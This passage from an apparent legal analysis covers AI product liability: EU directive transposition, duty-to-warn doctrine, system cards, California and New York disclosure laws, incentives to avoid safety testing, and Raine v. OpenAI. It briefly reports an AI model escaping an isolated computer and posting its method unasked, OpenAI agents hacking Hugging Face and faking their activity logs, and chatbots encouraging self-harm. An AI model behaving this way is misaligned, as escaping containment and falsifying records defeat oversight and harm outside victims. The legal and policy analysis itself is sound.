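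Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November and scheduled the final vote for 25 November. The proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

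| Country | Progress | Development-risks defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Law adopted December 2025 | Kept, but limited for medicines used as instructed |
| Croatia | Law adopted July 2026 | Kept |
| Germany | Law adopted October 2026 | Kept, except for genetic engineering |
| Sweden | Committee approval November 2026 | Kept |
| Finland | Draft published February 2026 | Excluded |

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, also lists Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Slovakia among the countries whose drafts keep the defence. Germany also leaves certain medicines to a separate law.

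Delay can leave victims without a claim, because a directive does not apply directly between private parties. Sweden's existing product liability law covers physical products but not standalone software. If a developer launches a model there in mid-December and it injures someone, the victim may have no product liability claim unless the new law applies retroactively. Models already on the market, such as Claude Fable 5.2, remain under the old rules, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an existing product under the new ones.

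According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Northern Ireland will also adopt the PLD, as required by the Belfast Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement. The rest of the United Kingdom still has the 1987 Act that the Commission challenged.

Jones Day warns that differences over the defence could encourage forum shopping, in which claimants sue wherever the law suits them best. EU choice-of-law rules limit this, because a product claim usually follows the law of the country where the victim lives, provided that the manufacturer marketed the product there. A Swede cannot normally rely on Finnish law just by suing in Helsinki. For the same reason, Finland's exclusion of the defence will have little effect on developers' decisions. Finland has only about 1% of the EU's population, so a developer that launches a model across the EU will base its plans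 mainly on the law in other member states.

Article 18 of the PLD allows a state to keep an existing exclusion of the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. This matters to Luxembourg, which, like Finland, excluded the defence under the old directive. Other countries cannot simply copy Finland, because a new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. The government must also send the Commission its proposal and reasons, then wait up to six months for an opinion.

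A government could try to use this procedure to remove the defence for frontier AI models. The German government justifies excluding genetic engineering from the defence by arguing that the technology may cause damage nobody could foresee during development, and that victims should still be compensated. The same argument applies to frontier models, but Germany has kept the defence for them. Of the departures that Reed Smith lists, only Finland's general exclusion covers AI.

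## The duty to warn and the disclosure of capabilities

A developer that knows of a danger in its model, or could have discovered it, may be liable for an injury solely because it did not warn the right people. Companies do not have to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known. It is probably generally known by now that chatbots make mistakes, but not that a particular chatbot's safeguards weaken after several hours of conversation.

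Even an obvious danger can require a warning if people don't know about a safer way to use the product. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999), a 17-year-old working in a New York grocery lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the manufacturer liable for not telling workers that guards existed, even though everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. A developer that offers app companies an optional filter for conversations about suicide may similarly have to make sure those companies know it exists.

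### What makes a warning adequate

The 1998 Restatement directs courts to consider a warning's content, clarity and forcefulness, and the people likely to use the product. In *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr* (1992), two Spanish-speaking workers in Miami used linseed oil, and their oily rags ignited spontaneously. The label warned of this only in English. Because the oil's sellers had advertised in Spanish, a federal judge let a jury decide whether the label needed Spanish text or pictures. Frontier models can converse in dozens of languages, but their system cards are usually in English.

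In the earlier example, a developer's tests show that its model begins to encourage self-harm in conversations lasting several hours. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes would not warn users about this. A message after an hour that describes the problem and suggests stopping would be much better. It might still fail with a user who is already in crisis, so the developer may also need to warn parents when they set up a child's account.

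### When another company runs the app

Many people use a model through another company's app and never deal with the developer. American law has two main rules about when a manufacturer can rely on someone else's knowledge.

Under the **learned-intermediary rule**, a drug company usually has to warn only the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits each patient. Under the **sophisticated-user rule**, a company doesn't have to warn trained people about dangers their training should have taught them. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer owed him no warning, because technicians with his training could be expected to know the danger.

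The same court extended the second rule to middlemen in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A man with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, sued a company that had supplied asbestos to the pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville. The court said a supplier can leave it to its customer to warn users on two conditions. The supplier must have warned the customer adequately or know that the customer is aware of the specific danger, and it must actually and reasonably rely on the customer to pass the warning on. The supplier lost. Johns-Manville knew about the dangers of asbestos in general, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous the supplier's type of asbestos was.

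This ruling fits a developer that sells model access to a company running a companion app for teenagers. The learned-intermediary rule would not help the developer, because nobody at the app company decides whether the model suits each teenager. The rule might help if the customer were a hospital whose doctors reviewed the model's suggestions before acting on them. The app company is sophisticated about chatbots in general but cannot know about the long-conversation flaw unless the developer tells it. Even then, it may be unreasonable for the developer to rely on the company to warn users, because the company earns more when teenagers talk for longer. The developer could require the app to display a warning, check that it does, and cut off access if it doesn't.

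Two proposals would make it harder to pass responsibility along the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, would require warnings adequate for both app companies and end users, and would void contract terms that make customers cover a developer's liability. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in Congress, would let victims recover from the app company if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill. App companies would then have a strong reason to demand full information about a model before building on it.

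### Whether a warning would have changed anything

A claimant also has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, which is difficult because nobody can observe how she would have reacted. Many courts therefore apply a **heeding presumption**, assuming that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the company produces evidence that she would not. Ramakrishnan cites this as one way courts ease the burden of proving causation. Not every state has adopted the presumption.

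Chat logs give AI developers unusually good evidence for rebutting the presumption that a user would have heeded a warning. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A company can use this record to argue that one more warning would have made no difference. The argument is weaker if the missing warning should have gone to the parents, who never saw those messages.

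A good warning does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger rim, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and included a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a verdict for the mechanic because competitors already used a safer design. Likewise, the on-screen message would not protect the developer from a design claim if it could cheaply fix the long-conversation flaw by restarting the model's safeguards every hour. The recitals to the PLD similarly state that a company cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

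### Whether a system card is a warning

System cards mix statements that have different legal effects. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model it gave only to selected organisations, includes all of the following.

| What the card says, in substance | Type of statement | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with access should not use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse | Warning to users | The organisations with access |
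| An earlier version, told to try to escape from an isolated computer, succeeded and then posted details of its method online without being asked | Report to experts | Researchers, regulators and other developers |
| The model is the best aligned that Anthropic has released (it behaves most nearly as the company intends) | Assurance of safety | Anyone deciding whether to trust the model |

Only the first statement works as a warning, because it identifies a danger and a way to avoid it. It was probably adequate for its audience, since the organisations with access had security experts who could be expected to read the card. The same sentence would do little to warn users of a public chatbot, since hardly any of them will ever open the card.

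Other developers can use the report of the escape to test their own models for the same behaviour, but an ordinary user could not act on it. The report may also help a claimant prove that Anthropic knew its models could behave this way.

### Assurances of safety

An assurance can create liability even if the company honestly believed it. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a 13-year-old was practising with the "Golfing Gizmo", a ball on an elastic cord, when the ball hit him on the head and caused brain damage. The box read "Completely safe ball will not hit player". The Supreme Court of California held the sellers liable for misrepresentation and for breach of warranty without requiring proof that they had been careless.

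An express warranty is a statement of fact or a promise about goods that becomes part of the bargain, not an opinion or vague sales talk. Under the Restatement's misrepresentation rule, a seller is liable for physical harm if someone relied on a false statement of an important fact about the product. Both rules developed for physical goods, so a developer could argue that neither covers a hosted model.

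If a developer's model card says "We believe the model is safe," that is probably an opinion, but "The model passed our self-harm tests" is a factual claim that a court can check. The factual claim could mislead even if it is true. If the tests used only short conversations and the developer knew that the model failed in long ones, an app company that bought access because of the claim would have a good case for misrepresentation. A teenager who never saw the card would have a much weaker case because she did not rely on the claim.

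Qualifying an assurance reduces the company's legal risk. Anthropic's card also says that Mythos Preview probably carries more alignment-related risk than any model the company previously released, because its greater abilities allow it to do more damage. Someone who read both statements could not reasonably take the assurance as a promise that the model was harmless. An advertisement that repeated only the assurance would carry more legal risk.

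Assurances can also help the company in court. Ramakrishnan notes that in the Raine case, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o had passed its mental-health tests. Publishing good results gives a developer evidence of care, but only if the tests measured the danger that caused the injury.

### What warnings cannot do

The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus usually have never used the model, so no warning to its users could have protected them. But the duty of care can require more than a warning. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to not selling the product at all. When the people in danger cannot protect themselves, the developer may have to restrict access instead. A warning can still help if it reaches someone who can protect them, such as a software company.

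Developers that fear lawsuits may also warn about so much that users miss the risk that matters. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker burned in a propane fire argued that the label on the gas cylinders should have said more. The federal appeals court rejected his claim, observing that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The ruling also partly answers the problem, because it shows that courts can refuse to reward long lists. The 244-page Mythos card was not meant to be a consumer label and is far too long for one. A developer can publish a document of that length for experts and also show users a two-sentence warning when they need it.

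Announcing that a model can do something dangerous may attract people who want to do it. But the law requires only a reasonable warning, and a developer can usually describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it can say that a model helps novices culture viruses without publishing the prompts that worked. Criminals can still learn from the announcement which model to try, so it is safest when the developer has already restricted access. If the model has found flaws in other companies' software, the developer can tell those companies privately and publish the details after they have fixed them.

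The most serious objection is that a duty based on knowledge rewards companies for not finding out. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is especially strong for AI. In other dangerous industries, regulators can punish companies that fail to test and disclose, which offsets the fear that test results will end up in court. Frontier developers have had no comparable regulator.

The usual reply is that the duty also covers dangers the company *should* have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. This standard works much less well where no standard test exists, as with the development-risks defence, because a claimant would have to prove that a reasonable company would have invented one. Switching to strict liability would help only partly, because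 evidence that the company knew of the danger could still increase the damages.

### Laws that require disclosure before anyone is hurt

A failure to warn leads to liability only if someone is injured and sues. Legislators have begun to require disclosure whether or not anyone is injured, mainly about the largest risks. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to be in the stricter category.

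| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Main disclosures | Public safety framework, and a public report on each new model | The same | Technical documents for regulators on request, and information for companies that build on the model |
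| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, copies most of these requirements but requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail".

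These rules affect staged release because both states exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer can send a model to outside testers without publishing anything, but it must publish the report before or when it gives the model to its first ten customers. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of models it uses internally.

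Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. They also let developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers, because it preserves the evidence without making it public.

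The state laws cover a much narrower range of risks than the duty to warn. They address catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves falls outside this definition, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without disclosing that danger.

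The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke deception. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, a California official said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That conclusion is questionable because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking rather than deception. The attorney general has opened an investigation.

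OpenAI has since asked California to go further and require monitoring for cybersecurity incidents while developers train and test their models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Smaller competitors might struggle with the cost, which could benefit OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recommends ensuring that governments receive enough information about serious incidents.

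New York's shorter deadline should help. Both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that has told the police must still report to New York's new AI office within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

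The American penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $900 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million per violation in California. Its investors and customers might care more about a public finding that it had lied about safety than about the fine.

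None of these laws specifies which tests a developer should run. SB 53 requires a company to publish the results of the assessments its own framework promises, so a company that promises fewer assessments has less to publish. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their frameworks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Such audits could reduce this problem, but an auditor who checks compliance with a weak framework may find nothing wrong.

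### Whether a victim can use a breach

Wilson Sonsini explains that only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and that the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private suits for violations. By contrast, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's companion chatbot law, SB 1119, signed in September, lets children sue over harm caused by violations of its safety rules.

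SB 53 and the RAISE Act preserve existing legal remedies, so a victim can still sue for negligence and may be able to use a violation as evidence. Under the doctrine of **negligence per se**, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that occurred. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the company can rebut.

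The violation most useful to a victim would be a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that can help make biological weapons until outsiders have tested its safeguards. The developer releases one without the tests, and a criminal uses it to infect 100 people. The victims could argue that SB 53 turned the promise into a legal duty, and that keeping it would have prevented the attack. In New York, the developer would reply that this was in effect a private suit for a violation. Developers may also make vaguer promises to reduce the risk of such claims.

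A late incident report would usually help a victim less, because the injury has already happened. But it could matter to victims of a second attack if a prompt report of the first would have led the authorities to warn them.

The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages either, but the PLD may make a violation more useful to their claims than it would be in America. A court must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is plausibly such a requirement, but its duty to prepare technical documents probably is not. The manufacturer could still try to rebut the presumption.

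## When a developer's own tests are used against it

Much of the evidence a victim needs is in the developer's own files. In the earlier example of a model that encourages self-harm in long conversations, suppose that staff describe the flaw in a report and their managers release the model anyway. If a user then harms himself, the report helps his lawyers prove causation, because it describes the model doing to testers what it apparently did to him. It also proves that the company knew of the danger, and a jury that thinks the company ignored a known danger may add punitive damages. Federal courts usually don't let a claimant use a later repair as proof of fault, but no similar rule excludes test results.

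A company that foresees this may prefer not to run the test, not to write down the result, or not to tell anyone. Ramakrishnan points out that the market already discourages companies from looking for bad news about their products, and that the threat of lawsuits discourages them further.

Claimants use what developers disclose. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite the company's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and that Iowa added a separate claim over its testing of autonomous agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs begin their complaint with the same attack, then cite reports that several developers were investigating thousands of similar events. OpenAI would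 have gained little by staying silent about the attack, because Hugging Face could have reported it. But a developer that searches its logs for incidents nobody else has noticed may create evidence that would otherwise not exist.

### When the same record helps the developer

Records are also the best proof of reasonable care. A developer that tested for a danger, recorded the results, fixed the problem and tested again can show a jury each step. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance. They add that requiring aviation software companies to document their work throughout a program's life has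 helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

The comparisons with nuclear power and aviation are less encouraging than they seem. Regulators in both industries require extensive records, so a company can't gain by not keeping them. American law also caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court was more optimistic that companies would keep testing voluntarily. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of the shipping company's safety meetings, and the company argued that disclosure would discourage candid reviews. The court rejected this argument for routine reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

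An example with invented figures shows when that reasoning works. A model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. Without a test record, victims would recover 30% of their losses on average. Testing for the flaw costs $1 million. If the developer finds it, a partial fix that halves the harm costs another $4 million.

| | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
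|---|---|---|
| No test | $3 million | $10 million |
| Test, and juries see the record as proof of care (victims recover 10%) | $2.3 million | $6.8 million |
| Test, and juries see the record as proof of recklessness (victims win 80% of the time and get double damages) | $9.8 million | $6.8 million |

The test is worth running for society whether or not juries give the developer credit for it, but the developer will run it only if it expects that credit. If the fix removed the flaw completely, the developer would test however it expected juries to respond, because nobody would be injured and its expected cost would be $1.8 million. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for flaws that a developer can find but cannot fully remove. Frontier models have many such flaws, since training usually makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

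### What economists predict

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell examined the decision to investigate a risk. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it buys information whenever it expects the information to save more than it costs. In the example above, a developer that paid for all the harm would expect to lose $10 million without the test and $6.8 million with it, so it would test.

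Under negligence law, a developer can protect itself by knowing little if courts ask only whether it acted reasonably given what it knew. Courts can restore the incentive to investigate by also asking whether the developer should have found out more, but as with the duty to warn, this works poorly where no standard test exists.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that consumers are better off if a company must publish the information it already has about a risk. But a company has more reason to investigate risks if it can advertise good results and withhold bad ones, so voluntary disclosure can produce more information and may even be better overall. They found the same result whether companies faced no liability or liability for negligence. Under strict liability, it made no difference whether disclosure was mandatory,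 because a company that pays for all the harm its product causes gains nothing by hiding the risk.

This finding bears directly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which make developers disclose test results but let them promise fewer tests. A law that also required particular tests would avoid the problem if legislators or regulators knew which tests to require.

### How jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

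Some experimental evidence supports the example's least favourable case, in which jurors punish the company for its own analysis. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car whose faulty electrical system caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million. Some participants read that the company had done no formal analysis. Others read that it had compared the cost of the redesign with the value of the lives it would save, and had decided against the redesign.

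The participants tended to award more in punitive damages against a company that had done the analysis. They tended to award even more when the company valued each death at the government's figure of $3 million rather than at $800,000, the compensation that courts had awarded each family. Viscusi's explanation is that the larger number gave participants a higher starting point for working out a punishment.

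Viscusi's study is good evidence that jurors dislike seeing a price put on a life, a reaction lawyers also associate with the Ford Pinto litigation, but weaker evidence that they punish testing. In his cases the company used its analysis to justify leaving the danger in place, whereas an AI developer might discover a flaw and spend months reducing it. His participants also read short summaries and decided alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, and a judge can reduce their award.

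The experiment suggests that developers should worry particularly about a memo that estimates how many users a model will harm and concludes that stronger safeguards would lose the company too many subscriptions. Such a memo would be dangerous in court even if the calculation was sensible. A company may respond by making the same decision without writing down its reasons, which makes the decision harder to check.

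### Ignorance about causation

Shavell's case for strict liability assumes that victims can prove what injured them. Law professor Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) explains why this can be difficult. A person who blames a chemical for her cancer usually needs scientific studies showing that it can cause cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to pay for those studies but has a strong incentive not to, because she will probably lose her case without them. Strict liability would not help her, since she would still have to prove causation.

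Wagner proposed that courts presume causation when a manufacturer has failed to do basic safety testing, leaving the manufacturer to prove that its product was harmless. Margaret Berger, another legal scholar, went further the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. She proposed holding companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risk, without requiring victims to prove that the substance could cause their disease.

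A chatbot's words are usually easier to connect to an injury than a chemical is, because there is a record of the conversation that anyone can read. But it may be hard to tell whether a vulnerable user would have harmed himself anyway. A developer could study this by comparing what happens to similar users of different versions of its model, but outsiders rarely have the data to do so.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may make the problem worse. If a victim no longer has to prove carelessness, proof of causation becomes more valuable to her and more expensive for the company, so the company has more reason to avoid creating that proof. His example is the earlier comparison between a hosted model, whose developer can log its use, and open weights, which leave no such record. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyberattack would cause $1 billion of damage.

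| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that victims can trace it to the model | 80% | 20% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $20 million |
| Developer's expected payment, strict liability | $8 million | $4 million |
| Chance that a jury finds the release careless | 10% | 60% |
| Developer's expected payment, negligence | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |

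The more dangerous release costs the developer less under strict liability but more under negligence, because in a negligence case the developer must also consider what a jury would think of its decision to publish the weights.

This advantage depends on juries seeing a large difference between the two kinds of release. If juries found the open release careless less than 20% of the time, it would be cheaper under negligence too. They might well be lenient, since open models benefit researchers and small companies. Both rules also give the developer of a hosted model a reason to keep fewer logs, unless those logs help it catch criminals or defend itself.

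Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence creates a worse incentive in another respect, because it makes evidence of the company's own carelessness more important. Which problem matters more depends on the injury. When a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, the conversation shows which model was involved, so causation is hard to hide and Shavell's argument for strict liability is strong. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims may not know which model was used, and Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger.

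### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit over a frontier developer's testing concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

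The family also relies on OpenAI's monitoring, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never intervened. The flags can be used as evidence only because OpenAI had built a system to look for such messages, and without them it could more easily have argued that it had no way of knowing he was in danger.

OpenAI's records also help its defence. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company relied on its published scorecard of GPT-4o's safety tests and used Adam's conversations with ChatGPT to dispute causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

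The scorecard is a risky defence for OpenAI because it invites the family's lawyers to ask what the tests measured, who designed them, and whether any covered months of conversation like Adam's. But if the tests were thorough and the results good, the scorecard could be the company's strongest evidence against the claim that it rushed.

OpenAI continued to publish safety data after it was sued. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI can cite these figures as proof that it keeps improving its models, but a claimant who used the previous version can cite them as proof that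 it failed in almost a quarter of those conversations. The publication is evidence against the simplest prediction, that developers facing lawsuits will stop publishing bad results, although one company's behaviour under intense public pressure is weak evidence of what others do quietly.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 others, partly so that the claimants could share discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen suits. The claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side (MLex's *San Francisco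 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Four more suits followed in October, and Bernard and Hendrix write that the group behind these suits expects them to join the coordinated proceeding.

When lawsuits are coordinated, each test record matters more because it could affect many claims at once. An internal report that GPT-4o failed a mental-health test could help dozens of claimants, while a report that it passed a good test could help OpenAI defend against all of them.

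### Whether lawsuits bring the facts out

Lawsuits can also produce information that a company would have kept to itself. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence does this better than strict liability, because a claimant who has to prove carelessness must find out what the company knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Journalists, regulators and customers then learn this information too, and the harm to the company's reputation may deter it more than the compensation it pays.

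Ramakrishnan agrees that this is a benefit but doubts that it justifies making every victim prove carelessness. He thinks it unfair to make someone with a strong claim spend more on lawyers so that the public can learn about the company. He also thinks victims will investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct raises punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. The Raines pleaded strict liability but still built much of their case around OpenAI's decisions before the launch.

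So far, though, the suits have produced more allegations than evidence. The parties in *Garcia* moved towards settlement before a trial could establish what Character Technologies and Google knew. A developer with damaging records has good reason to settle early and ask for confidentiality, so the cases that would reveal the most may be the least likely to reach a jury. The state attorneys general may be less willing to settle privately, since they are suing on behalf of the public.

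If negligence suits are good at exposing internal documents, as Jacob and Shapira argue, companies have more reason not to write such documents.

### Penalties for hiding evidence

European claimants have traditionally had much less access to a defendant's documents than Americans. Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive narrows the gap. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also make the company present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the evidence were millions of lines of test output.

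If the company doesn't disclose evidence as ordered under Article 9, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This gives the company a strong reason not to hide a bad test result. The presumption doesn't apply to a test the company never ran, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

Other parts of Article 10 help victims when tests are missing. The court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut either presumption, but it will usually need test records to do so, and a developer without any would be in a worse position than one that had tested carefully. These rules help victims of a cyberattack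 less if they cannot show that a particular developer's model was probably involved.

The PLD also provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so proof that the developer knew of a flaw adds less to the damages it owes. The incentive to avoid testing should therefore be weaker in Europe, although a developer that discovers a new kind of flaw still loses the development-risks defence.

In the United States, Ramakrishnan's proposal to treat a model's malfunction as evidence of negligence would have a similar effect. If the company had to prove it took reasonable care, having no records would hurt it. He also supports the proposal because victims may struggle to find experts to explain a developer's files to a jury. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and some may still own shares in those companies.

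American companies sometimes ask their lawyers to commission sensitive tests so that the results might be privileged, but the privilege has limits. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. A company that withholds a test report as privileged generally can't also show the jury the favourable parts.

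### Requiring developers to keep records

American courts penalize companies more readily for destroying evidence than for never creating it. A federal judge can tell the jury to assume that a company's lost electronic records were unfavourable to it, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before anyone has threatened to sue, will usually face no penalty.

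A legislature could require developers to keep safety-test results and records of suspected misuse for several years, and tell courts to infer that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Developers would then no longer benefit from deleting records, and might no longer benefit from running tests without recording the results. The rule would work best if the law listed the required records, since otherwise a company could argue that it never had a duty to create a particular one.

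A law requiring developers to keep every test result and conversation would be a mistake, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. In 2025 a federal judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, and the company objected that this violated its users' privacy. A narrower law could cover only test results and any conversations that the developer's systems flagged as dangerous. Developers would still have a reason to flag fewer conversations, unless the law also set a minimum standard for monitoring.

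A developer has no logs for a model that people run on their own computers, so such a rule cannot make it produce them. A court could presume that an untraceable attack used a particular open model, but several models might have been capable of it, and the developer would have no records to show that its own wasn't used.

### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make it expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks. A developer that lost a case to a victim would pay additional damages, to her or to the government, if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm. It would also pay more if it had not hired competent, independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers who had not hired such experts could be personally liable.

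In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay $3 million if it did not test and $9.8 million if it tested and juries held the record against it. Testing would become the cheaper choice if the extra damages for not testing were a little more than twice the compensation. An award of that size is plausible and well below the level at which the US Supreme Court doubts that punitive damages are constitutional.

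A victim can collect extra damages only if she wins, and a developer that doesn't test makes it harder for her to win. If skipping the test reduced her average recovery from 30% of her losses to 10%, the extra damages would have to be almost nine times the compensation. They would also give no further incentive to a developer that was already unable to pay. Personal liability for managers avoids part of this second problem, because a manager who expects the company to fail may still want to protect his own assets. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants laws that require developers to investigate risks and give outsiders the power to check.

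### Outside evaluators who can publish

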